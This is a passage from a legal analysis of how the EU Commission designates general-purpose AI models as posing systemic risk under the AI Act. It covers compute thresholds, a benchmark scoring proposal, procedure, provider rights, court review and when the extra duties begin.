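The compute threshold's weaknesses were already well known when the duties began to apply. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported in February that efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores for its answers) were undermining the threshold.

**Efficiently trained models.** The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, for anyone to estimate the computation. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The shortcut of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the company left out some computation that should count, the total would have to triple to reach the threshold. V3 was nevertheless competitive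 with leading models of the time. (Because of its release date, it also falls under the transition rule for older models.)

The compute count also misses distilled models, because it leaves out the training of the parent model. When a company distils a competitor's model, the Commission cannot treat the result as a later stage of the original, so it would probably have to rely on the Annex XIII criteria to designate it.

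**Models that improve with tools or longer reasoning.** OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model, on 5 August 2025, three days after the duties began to apply. It reported that training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the peak speed and 50% utilisation in the Commission's example, this comes to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, excluding any computation used to generate synthetic data. Users can set the model to reason for longer, which generally improves its answers to hard questions. The computation used for this reasoning is not training computation, so it does not count towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

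Testers can underestimate a model in its first tests by giving it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. This happened to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in a study for the Commission, which also contains the most detailed proposal so far for classifying models by their test results.

### A proposal to test models instead of counting computation

In October, the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, published six studies by outside experts to inform its work on general-purpose models. They cover compute thresholds, generality, modified models, capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach. None states the Commission's position.

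Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest giving each model a single score based on several benchmarks. They ran four tests on 33 models: MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the most difficult level of MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for the dimension along which the models differ most. That dimension accounted for 69% of the variation, and the researchers interpret it as general capability. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

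Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator would choose a reference model, and every model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an example. DeepSeek-V3 would meet that threshold with a score of about 1.8, based on its results of 76% on MMLU-Pro, 55% on GPQA-diamond, 66% on MATH and 88% on HumanEval.

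| Model | Score | Approximate training computation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 2.79 | Not published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| OpenAI GPT-4o (reference) | 0.99 | Not published |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 0.94 | Not published |
| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-R1 (faulty test) | −2.66 | Somewhat more than V3 |

Training compute was a poor guide to performance in the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Llama took more than ten times as much compute as V3 and is well above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it scored lower than both V3 and the reference model. Parameter count was no better a guide, since Alibaba's Qwen2.5 beat Llama with 72 billion parameters against 405 billion.

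The result depends heavily on the choice of reference model. Nine of the 33 models, including DeepSeek-V3, would qualify if the reference were GPT-4o, but only two would if it were o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues considered GPT-4o out of date by July 2025 and suggested o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic choices. They recommend updating the tests and the threshold every six months. Such updates would put the moving frontier of paragraph 38 into practice, and a model could then fall below the threshold without having changed.

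The proposed testing would run in stages to keep costs down. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The others would need at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH to move on to the remaining tests. Those would include agentic tasks, such as fixing real software and doing machine-learning engineering. The percentages are illustrative.

The staged procedure would have wrongly dismissed DeepSeek-R1 after the first test. The model kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer, so it scored 50% on MMLU-Pro and finished 31st of the 33 models. The researchers point out this fault and describe their work as a proof of concept. Their table contains at least one other doubtful figure. It shows Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, beating o1-preview on the hardest mathematics problems by 73.3% to 73.0%, possibly because the researchers filled some gaps in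 the data statistically.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) addresses the earlier question of whether a model is general-purpose at all. It proposes using a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels to measure a model's capabilities in separate domains, such as logical reasoning, and then combining the results into one measure of generality. For designation, the separate results might be more useful than the combined one, because a model that is average overall can still be exceptional in the one domain that makes it dangerous.

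### How far can the Commission rely on benchmarks?

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models, and benchmarks make that comparison directly. They would identify distilled and efficiently trained models that fall below the compute threshold. They are also fairly cheap. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding a test if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

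The rankings in their study were stable. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when the researchers removed any one of the four tests, and averaged 0.98 when they removed 20 of the models at random. But a stable ranking does not settle borderline cases. Mistral Large missed the GPT-4o line by 0.05 points, and fewer than two extra percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have put it above it. A provider in that position would have good reason to challenge a decision based on the score alone.

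Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The researchers treat a test as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and they thought HumanEval might have reached that point by May 2025. The lobby-register submission cites saturation, rapid turnover and the lack of standard methods as reasons why providers cannot yet rely fully on benchmarks for legal certainty. It still calls for the Commission to offer a capability-based *option* alongside computation.

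Legal certainty is a bigger problem for notification than for designation. A provider that has to assess its own model needs to know the tests and the threshold in advance, but public questions can leak into training data and inflate the results. When the Commission assesses the model itself, it can use private questions and repeat a test if the first result looks wrong. Testing a model that has already been released also reduces the risk that the developer has made it look weak, because developers have little reason to sell customers a deliberately weakened version. The researchers recommend that the regulator's results prevail if they are substantially better than the provider's using the same methods.

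A model's scores on general tests still do not show whether it is dangerous. None of the four tests in the worked example measures whether a model can work autonomously, help with a biological weapon or manipulate people. The Commission would need separate evaluations for these abilities, and such evaluations usually require specialists. In July 2026, the AI Office discussed with experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. The system is meant for models already classed as posing systemic risk, but the same standards would make sense for tests that could lead to a designation.

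## What steps lead to a designation, and how can a provider contest it?

Before the Commission can designate a model, it has to learn that the model meets the requirements. Recital 113, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page reproduces, mentions the AI Office's own monitoring and alerts from the scientific panel. The recital covers models whose providers failed to notify the Commission and models that nobody knew met the requirements. The last sentence of Article 52(1) does not require fault either, so a provider that miscounted its training computation cannot avoid designation by showing that it made an honest mistake.

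Article 89(2) gives downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on top of a model, the right to complain. According to paragraph 105 of the European Commission's Guidelines, the complaint must give reasons and allege an infringement of the Act. A suspected failure to notify qualifies, but leaving a popular model below the compute threshold unreported does not, because it breaks no rule. A customer can still write to the AI Office about such a model, and the Commission can then act on its own initiative.

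Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 has extended the protection of the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. A typical case would be an engineer who reports that the company left synthetic data out of its estimate. The protection is less certain for an employee who reports only that a model is more capable than the public thinks, since that may not be an infringement.

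### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Its members serve for two years and may not work for a model provider. They can start preparing a qualified alert without a request from the AI Office.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can issue an alert only if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (point (a)) or meets the conditions of Article 51 (point (b)). The alert must include a contact point for the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add anything else it considers relevant, including information it gathered itself.

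The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. An alert needs the support of a majority of all panel members, or 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only once the alert is complete. Before using those powers, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. The designation itself has no deadline.

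The panel has limited means of investigating on its own. It can hold a hearing with outside parties if at least three members ask for one. To get information from a provider, it must go through the Commission. The member in charge of the task needs the backing of a third of the panel (20 members) and must show that the work cannot be done without the information. The AI Office can refuse the request.

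### Why Article 52(4) mentions only one ground

Article 52(4) allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert under Article 90(1)(a), which covers concrete risks. It does not mention Article 90(1)(b), which covers alerts that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, even though that seems a more natural reason to classify a model.

This could be a drafting mistake. Recital 113 describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that may belong in the systemic-risk class, which is closer to point (b), and Article 51(1)(b) refers to alerts in general. Article 91(3) contains a similar error. It cites Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks, but those are in Article 68(3), while Article 68(2) contains the criteria for selecting experts. The Commission used the correct reference when it wrote the panel's rules.

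The limitation makes some sense, however, because a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(b) only once the Commission decides that it does. An alert under Article 90(1)(b) is therefore useful only for a model with high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can designate under Article 52(1). For any other model, the panel would have to identify a concrete risk.

Which explanation is right matters little in practice, because the Commission can treat an alert under point (b) as information and designate the model on its own initiative. It would be sensible for the Commission to say in the decision that it is doing so, so that the provider cannot argue that it relied on the wrong kind of alert.

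### Requests for information

The Commission can require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

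The link to compliance could cause difficulties when the Commission considers a designation under Article 52(4). The Commission could easily justify asking the company with the popular model how much computation it used for training, because the answer shows whether the company should have notified the Commission about the model. But if the Commission asks how many European businesses use the model, the company could object that no duty depends on this number.

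A qualified alert from the scientific panel may be more useful for obtaining evidence than for making designation possible, since the Commission can designate a model without one. After an alert, Article 90(2) allows the Commission to use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", and the matter can be whether the model poses systemic risk. Without an alert, the Commission could rely on Article 53(3), which requires providers to cooperate with it as necessary when it exercises its powers. That argument is reasonable, but no court has considered it yet.

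### Evaluations of the model

After consulting the AI Board, the AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient (Article 92(1)(a)). It can also use these tests to investigate the systemic risks of models "with systemic risk", particularly after an alert about a concrete risk (Article 92(1)(b)).

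As worded, Article 92(1)(b) does not cover a model that the Commission is still deciding whether to designate. The AI Office could use Article 92(1)(a) if it suspected that the provider had failed to notify a model with high-impact capabilities. If it suspected only that the model had an equivalent impact, it would have to rely on the broader wording of Article 90(2) after an alert. The provider could reply that Article 90(2) allows the use of existing powers only when their conditions are met. The Commission would answer that an alert about a concrete risk would often be pointless if the Commission could not test the model before designating it.

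The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how evaluations work. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to a model through an application programming interface, and for access to its source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. It can demand the same level of access as the provider's employees have, and can require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity. If logging stayed on, the provider could see the private test questions and train later versions of the model on them.

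The Commission can select outside experts through an open call, keep a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When checking whether an expert is independent, the Commission must look at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert in writing.

The AI Office can often test a released model without using these powers, by downloading an open model or buying access to a closed one. This access is enough for most of the benchmarks relevant to Annex XIII, although it may not show what the model can do without its safeguards.

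### The first year, without powers to investigate

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office as limited to informal contact with providers until August 2026, although the Commission could already designate models. The scientific panel could not help either, because it had no members for most of that year and Article 90 did not yet apply.

For evidence, the Commission could still read published model documentation, use outside estimates of training computation, run its own tests on released models and ask providers to answer questions voluntarily. Article 53, which already applied, also required providers without an open-source exemption to give the AI Office their technical documentation on request, but the Commission could not fine a provider that refused.

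A designation during that year would have been lawful but harder to defend. EU institutions must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially before deciding, and the lack of investigative powers would not have excused a decision based on guesses. The lack of these powers was a bigger obstacle to designations based on reach than to those based on benchmark results, because usage figures are often private.

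### The provider's rights before a decision

Providers facing designation have the same procedural rights that the European Commission describes for rejected rebuttals in paragraph 36 of the Guidelines, although the paragraphs on designation do not repeat them. The rights come from Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Commission cites in paragraph 36. That article applies whenever an EU institution is about to take an individual decision that would adversely affect someone. A designation adversely affects the provider by imposing extra duties on it.

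Article 94 of the Act adds another legal basis by applying Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, with the necessary changes, to providers of general-purpose models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). Article 18 requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how it can appeal, and normally give it at least 10 working days to respond beforehand. Authorities can shorten or skip this hearing in urgent cases. Article 94 began to apply on 2 August 2026, so before then providers had to rely on the Charter and general principles of EU law.

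The wording of Article 94 does not limit it to enforcement measures, although one could argue for that limit because the article sits in the chapter on enforcement and not in Chapter V. If that argument succeeded, the provider would keep its Charter rights but lose the minimum of 10 working days.

In July 2026, the European Commission set more detailed rules that apply only to proceedings that may lead to a fine. They give a company at least 21 days to respond, allow up to 50 pages of written observations, and create a procedure for its outside lawyers and experts to see confidential documents. A provider facing designation therefore cannot claim the 21 days.

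A hearing can be very short. When the Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, under the Digital Markets Act, it sent its preliminary views on 26 July 2023 and received the reply on 2 August, according to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024). The Court rejected ByteDance's complaint that the Commission had infringed its rights of defence. Such haste would be harder to justify under the AI Act, because the Digital Markets Act gives the Commission 45 working days to designate a company, while Article 52 of the AI Act sets no deadline. Even if a hearing is defective, the EU courts annul the decision on that ground only if a proper hearing might have led to a different outcome.

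### The public list

Under Article 52(6), the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. The list must cover all such models, including those that providers notified themselves. The article sets no deadline for the first list. It also requires no details beyond the models themselves, so the Commission can decide whether to add the date or legal basis of each classification.

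The list does not determine whether a model is classified as posing systemic risk, so a provider cannot use the fact that its model is not listed as a defence. But for companies that build on a model, a listing may be the only public sign that its status has changed since they adopted it.

The Commission must protect trade secrets and confidential business information when it publishes the list. That duty could justify leaving out technical details or the name of an unreleased model, but it is a much weaker reason for omitting a model that customers can already buy.

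### Reassessment after a designation

Under Article 52(5), a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed since the decision. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. The company with the popular model could point out that most of its business users had moved to a competitor, or that the leading models had improved so much that its own was no longer comparable. It could not use Article 52(5) to argue that the Commission had misread the benchmark results.

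The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The text imposes no new waiting period if the Commission declines to reassess, so a provider with better evidence could presumably return sooner.

This right exists only for designations under Article 52(4), because Article 52(5) expressly refers to that paragraph. Recital 111, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, refers more generally to a provider whose model "has been designated", which could include designations for failure to notify, but a recital cannot override the article.

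| How the model entered the class | Decision to challenge in court | Reassessment under Article 52(5) |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notified it and did not argue against classification | None | No |
| The provider notified it and the Commission rejected its arguments | The rejection | No |
| The provider did not notify it and the Commission designated it under Article 52(1) | The designation | No |
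| The Commission designated it under Article 52(4) | The designation | Yes, after six months |

The table shows a significant gap for ageing models. Suppose a provider notified the Commission in 2025 of a leading model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By 2029 the model may be far behind the frontier, but the presumption still applies because its training total never goes down. Article 52(2) lets the provider submit arguments only with its notification, and the Act gives it no later opportunity, even though a weaker model that the Commission designated for its reach could have its designation removed.

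The provider could argue that its model stops being a systemic-risk model once it no longer matches the most advanced models. Article 51(1)(a) is written in the present tense, and the Commission accepts that the required level of capabilities changes over time. But stopping compliance on that basis would be risky, because the provider would be judging its own model while the presumption remained in force. Asking the Commission for a decision would be safer. The Guidelines do not provide for such requests, but the Commission could answer one voluntarily, and the principle of equal treatment gives it a good reason to do so. A future amendment could extend Article 52(5) to all systemic-risk models.

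### Going to court

A provider can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul a designation under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The provider has two months from the day the Commission notifies it of the decision, plus a standard extension of 10 days. The grounds include lack of competence, serious procedural errors and misinterpretation of the law. The Court can annul the designation but cannot replace the Commission's assessment with its own. After an annulment, the Commission may adopt a new decision that corrects the error.

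A provider that waits for a reassessment to contest a mistake in the original designation will be too late. If the Commission notified a provider of its designation on 1 June 2027, the provider would have until 11 August to challenge it in court. It could not request a reassessment until December, and then only on new grounds.

A provider that notified its model without objecting has no decision to challenge. It would probably have to wait until the Commission took a measure against it, such as a fine, and dispute the classification when it challenges that measure. A provider also cannot bring an action against an alert from the scientific panel, since the alert does not change its legal position.

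Bringing an action does not suspend the designation. The provider can ask the Court's president to suspend it temporarily, but must show a plausible case, an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, and a balance of interests that favours suspension. ByteDance made such a request in November 2023, arguing, according to Macfarlanes, that the duties would harm its business and innovation efforts. The president refused in February 2024. In September 2023, Amazon obtained the suspension of its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a library of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice's vice-president reversed this six months later. The cost of testing a model is unlikely to count as irreparable harm, because money can usually compensate for it. A provider that risked having to disclose valuable secrets would have a better argument.

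The main case can take years. The General Court ruled on Amazon's designation more than two and a half years after the Commission's decision. ByteDance got a judgment in eight months under an expedited procedure, but it had to drop some of its arguments to qualify. Both periods are long compared with the commercial life of many models.

### How closely the courts review designations

No court has yet ruled on a designation under the AI Act, but the General Court has reviewed similar Commission decisions designating large online platforms as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act or as "very large online platforms" under the Digital Services Act.

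ByteDance did not dispute that it met the Digital Markets Act's numerical thresholds, but argued that it was still not a gatekeeper. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, well above the required 45 million. The Court dismissed ByteDance's action. According to the Court's summary, reprinted in Lawyers Week, the Commission had made some errors, but they did not affect the lawfulness of its decision. A provider contesting a designation under the AI Act would likewise have to show that an error affected the outcome.

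The ruling is especially relevant to providers that try to rebut the compute presumption. Under Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act, a company's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission uses the same word in paragraph 37 of its Guidelines. The EU's General Court also noted that separating numerical arguments from qualitative ones can be artificial. This suggests that a provider should be free to explain why its model is less capable or less important than the figures imply.

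ByteDance has appealed. At the hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said that 70% to 80% of TikTok users also used other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups could still depend on TikTok. A similar dispute could arise over a widely used AI model, because many businesses use several models and can switch between them.

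In October 2026, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court, proposed dismissing the appeal. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) explains that Biondi would require the company to rebut the presumption with a "high degree of plausibility". This is more than raising doubts but less than near certainty. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the judges. If they agree with it, providers could use it to resist a stricter reading of "manifestly" in the Guidelines.

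The Digital Services Act cases concern how users are counted and whether the threshold itself is legal. The online fashion retailer Zalando argued that the Commission should count only the people exposed to offers from outside sellers. In September 2025, the General Court allowed the Commission to count all of Zalando's visitors, more than 83 million, because the company could not tell which of them had seen such offers. A model provider that cannot separate active users from dormant accounts may face the same problem under Annex XIII.

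Amazon had itself reported more than 45 million monthly users (Pingen, 2025, in *GC*), so it challenged the rule that set the threshold. The General Court examined that challenge (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2026) but dismissed the action in November 2025. According to the consumer organisation BEUC (2025), which intervened on the Commission's side, the Court accepted that the duties could interfere with Amazon's fundamental rights but found this justified. AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reported that Amazon said it intended to appeal. A model provider could challenge the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the same way, but the ruling suggests that it would struggle.

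Companies sometimes win against the European Commission in court. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) reported that Meta won a partial victory in June 2026 in a case involving the Digital Markets Act.

A designation under Article 52(4) should be easier to challenge than any of the three platform decisions. ByteDance, Zalando and Amazon had all crossed a legal threshold, which left the Commission with much less to prove. Under Annex XIII, the Commission would have to explain why the model as a whole is equivalent to the most advanced ones, even if it had more than 10,000 business users. The EU courts usually leave the Commission some discretion over complex technical questions. But since the Court of Justice's 2005 merger judgment in *Tetra Laval*, they have also checked that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that it supports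 the conclusion. The Commission gets no discretion on purely legal questions, such as whether reach alone can justify a designation.

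## From what date do the extra obligations bind a model designated late?

Under the Commission's non-binding Guidelines, the start date depends on why the Commission designates the model. If it acts on its own initiative, the provider must meet the extra duties of Article 55 from the day it learns of the decision. If the provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the duties date back to the day the model met the capability condition, which may be many months earlier. The Act does not state either date, and no court has ruled on the question.

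### The Commission's two dates

Under paragraph 27 of the European Commission's Guidelines, a provider must comply with the extra obligations from the moment its model meets either condition in Article 51(1). The start dates under the two conditions differ because only the condition in Article 51(1)(b) requires a decision.

| What the Commission does | Effect on the extra duties, according to the Guidelines |
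|---|---|
| Designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria | They start when the provider learns of the decision |
| Designates a model after a failure to notify | They started when the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a) |
| Rejects a provider's arguments against classification | They started when the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a) |
| Accepts those arguments | They end when the provider learns of the decision |
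| Reverses an earlier acceptance | The model "becomes" a systemic-risk model, with no date given |

The date for own-initiative designations also follows from Article 297 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under that article, a decision addressed to a particular company takes effect when the institution notifies the company of it.

The Commission's treatment of accepted arguments is harder to defend. It says the duties end only once the provider learns that its arguments were accepted. This discourages providers who are confident in their arguments from ignoring the duties while they wait for a decision. But if a provider proves that its model never had high-impact capabilities, the model never met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and the presumption based on its training computation was wrong from the start. A provider fined for breaching the duties while it waited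 could raise this in its defence.

The Act does not say when the duties start if the Commission reverses a decision in the provider's favour. The date probably depends on the reason for the reversal. If the provider has since trained the model further, the duties should start when the improved model met the condition. If the provider misled the Commission, they should apply from the beginning. EU courts allow institutions to withdraw an unlawful favourable decision retroactively within a reasonable time, and a company that supplied misleading information cannot claim that it relied on the decision in good faith.

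### Two models released on the same day

Suppose two companies each release a language model in the EU on 1 March 2026, and both learn on 1 February 2027 that the Commission has designated their models. The smaller model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the Commission designated it on its own initiative because thousands of European businesses depend on it. The larger model took 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and its provider never notified the Commission. Neither company trains its model further after release.

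The larger model trained for 100 days from 1 October 2025, using a steady 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. It passed 10^25 FLOP on the 72nd day, 11 December. The company had reserved the chips on 1 September and could have predicted the total then, so it had to notify the Commission by 15 September.

| Date | Smaller model (8 × 10^24 FLOP) | Larger model (1.4 × 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | No notice due | Last day to notify |
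| 11 December 2025 | No change | Meets the capability condition |
| 1 March 2026 | Provider owes the ordinary duties of Article 53 | Provider owes the duties of Articles 53 and 55 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the ordinary duties | Commission can enforce both sets of duties |
| 1 February 2027 | Duties of Article 55 start | Designation confirms duties that have applied since release |

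By the time of the designation, the larger model had been on the market for 337 days. Its provider had been subject to the extra obligations throughout, while the smaller model's provider had not been subject to them at all, even if the two models performed equally well.

It is less clear whether the larger model's provider already owed these duties between 11 December and 1 March. Under recital 97, providers' obligations should apply once the model is on the market. But under recital 114, providers should evaluate the model, particularly before its first release, and the Commission expects them to assess risks throughout the lifecycle, which starts with pre-training. It is safer to establish a breach from the release date, because until then the company could still have decided not to offer the model in the EU.

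Suppose hackers steal the weights of both models in August 2026. The European Commission counts a serious cybersecurity breach like this as an incident that providers of systemic-risk models must report, so the larger model's provider has to report it without undue delay. The smaller model's provider does not have to report it at the time, and probably does not have to after its designation either. It does have to take the theft into account when it assesses the model's risks in 2027, because the stolen copies still exist.

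The date also matters for open-source models. If both companies had released their models under a qualifying licence, the smaller model's provider would have lost its exemption from the documentation duties on 1 February 2027, while the larger model's provider would never have been exempt.

The Commission could also base the larger model's designation on Annex XIII, for instance if the company disputed the estimate of its training computation. The duties would then have an undisputed start date of 1 February 2027. This would not cancel the earlier duties, because those come from Article 51(1)(a) and do not depend on the decision. To be safe, the Commission could rely on both provisions in its decision and state separately when the model met the capability condition.

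### Does a late designation only confirm existing duties?

The larger model's provider could argue that its duties started on 1 February 2027 too. Under the last sentence of Article 52(1), the Commission "may decide to designate" a model of which it has not been notified, which is odd wording for a model that already belongs to the class. Under Article 52(3), a model "shall be considered" to pose systemic risk once the Commission rejects its provider's arguments, which could also mean that the status begins with the rejection.

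The Commission has the better argument. Under Article 51(1), a model "shall be classified" as posing systemic risk if it meets either condition, and only point (b) mentions a decision. If point (a) required one too, there would be no reason for the difference. The provider's reading would also reward companies for failing to notify, because they would have no extra obligations until the Commission found out, while a competitor that notified on time would have to pay for evaluations and security from the start.

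EU State aid law treats unreported conduct similarly. A government that pays aid without notifying the Commission breaks the law when it pays. If the Commission later finds the aid incompatible with the internal market, the government must normally recover it with interest from the date of payment.

Commentators have written much more about which models count as posing systemic risk than about when they start to count, but some of their arguments affect the date. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient, and that the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they say, an advanced model with near-perfect guardrails would be classified as posing systemic risk even though it did not.

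If this view is right, crossing 10^25 FLOP would not trigger the extra obligations on its own. The larger model's provider could argue that its model had no significant impact on the Union market until autumn 2026, when many people began to use it.

Hacker and his co-authors are right that the Act leaves room for advanced models outside the systemic-risk class. But a model above the compute threshold can leave the class only through a Commission decision, so their argument does not postpone the start of the extra obligations. Article 52(2) is also a strong objection, because a provider must raise such arguments with its notification, and the provider here never sent one. The definition in Article 3(65) also covers reasonably foreseeable harm, which can exist on the day of release, and the Commission does not accept guardrails as a reason to leave the class.

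### When tests reveal the capabilities later

The hardest case is the distilled model from the earlier example. Its training took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its provider released it in March 2026, and in September an independent laboratory found that it matched the most advanced models. Suppose the Commission designates it on 1 February 2027.

Neither of the Commission's two categories fits this model. One covers models with capabilities "equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, but this model had high-impact capabilities themselves. The other covers providers that breached their duty to notify, and according to footnotes 6 and 7 of the Guidelines, this provider had no such duty.

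The argument for March 2026 rests on Article 51(1)(a), under which a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, whether or not anyone knows it has them. The distilled model was just as capable and just as dangerous before the tests as after them. Paragraph 27 of the Guidelines supports the same date, because it ties the duties to the moment when the model meets the condition.

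The case for February 2027 rests on the wording of the condition, which the European Commission reproduces as requiring that the model "has high impact capabilities evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools". "Evaluated" may only describe how to check for those capabilities, or it may be part of the condition, in which case a model that nobody has properly evaluated does not meet it. Article 3(64) gives the second reading some support by comparing a model with the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models. The Commission has also not yet specified the tests, so the provider could not have known in March 2026 what result was high enough.

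That kind of uncertainty matters in EU law. Lexxion's *The Principles of Legal Certainty and Protection of Legitimate Expectations* quotes a State aid judgment in which the Court of Justice required rules to be clear, precise and predictable, so that people can work out their position and act accordingly. The Court applied this requirement to the Commission's decisions as well as to legislation.

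Overall, the case for the duties starting in February 2027 is stronger than the case for March 2026. The wording alone slightly favours March 2026, because a model's capabilities do not depend on whether someone has measured them. But the wording also allows the later date, and EU courts prefer an interpretation that respects legal certainty where possible. The earlier date would impose duties that the provider had no reliable way of recognising. The Commission also loses little by accepting the later date, since it can designate the model under Article 52(4) as soon as it has convincing results.

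This conclusion is weaker if the provider knew more than the public did. If its own tests in February 2026 showed that the model matched the leading models, and it advertised the model on that basis, it can hardly claim ignorance. The Commission could then argue that the duties started at release. The provider would still have a reasonable defence, because nobody had told it which results would count.

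September 2026, when the laboratory published its results, is a possible compromise. But one laboratory's tests are not necessarily "appropriate" under Article 51(1)(a), and the Act does not let outside testers trigger a provider's duties. A sensible provider would begin assessing the risks then anyway.

The Commission would also need different evidence for the earlier date. The definition is a "moving target", as Hacker and colleagues put it, so to date the duties back to March 2026, the Commission would have to compare the version on sale then with the most advanced models of that month. Testing the model with newer tools in 2027 could exaggerate what it could do a year earlier.

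The Commission might even be able to prove that the model belonged to the class in March 2026 but not that it still did in February 2027. It would then need another reason to designate the model, such as its reach. Hacker and his co-authors want the Act to separate the definition of systemic risk from the criteria for applying Article 55. Those criteria could include a compute total, a benchmark score or a release date. Fixed criteria would remove most of the uncertainty about when the duties start.

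### Is the backdated duty retroactive?

The leading case on backdating, *Judgment of the Court of 25 January 1979* (1979), known as *Racke*, concerned a border charge on wine that a German company imported from Yugoslavia. The Commission had extended the charge to such wine from 26 February 1973, but the regulation was not available to the public until 12 March. The Court of Justice held that legal certainty generally prevents an EU measure from taking effect before its publication. It allowed exceptions where the measure's purpose requires one and the legitimate expectations of those affected are duly respected.

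The Court upheld the two weeks of backdating in *Racke*. Traders had to expect new charges when exchange rates moved, and the Commission had taken special steps to inform the industry on the day from which the charges applied.

Backdating the smaller model's duties to its release would probably fail this test. It would impose 11 months of past duties on a company that had received no warning, and it would not make anyone safer, since the company cannot go back and test the model in 2026. EU law therefore more or less requires the Commission to start the duties on the day the provider learns of the decision.

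The larger model's duties, by contrast, are not retroactive in the *Racke* sense. The EU published the Act in July 2024, and the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, before the model crossed the threshold that December. The designation only established what the Act already required. In *Racke*, the Court of Justice also stated that a measure cannot apply to people before they have had the opportunity to learn of it. The larger model's provider had that opportunity, and so did the company in the opening example that miscounted its computation, because it was mistaken about its own model, not about the law.

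The distilled model is an intermediate case. The Act had been in force since 2024, but the provider could not have learned from reading it that the model was in the class. *Racke* dealt with a regulation that people could not yet read, but its reasoning also applies quite well when a provider can read the rule and still cannot tell whether it covers a model.

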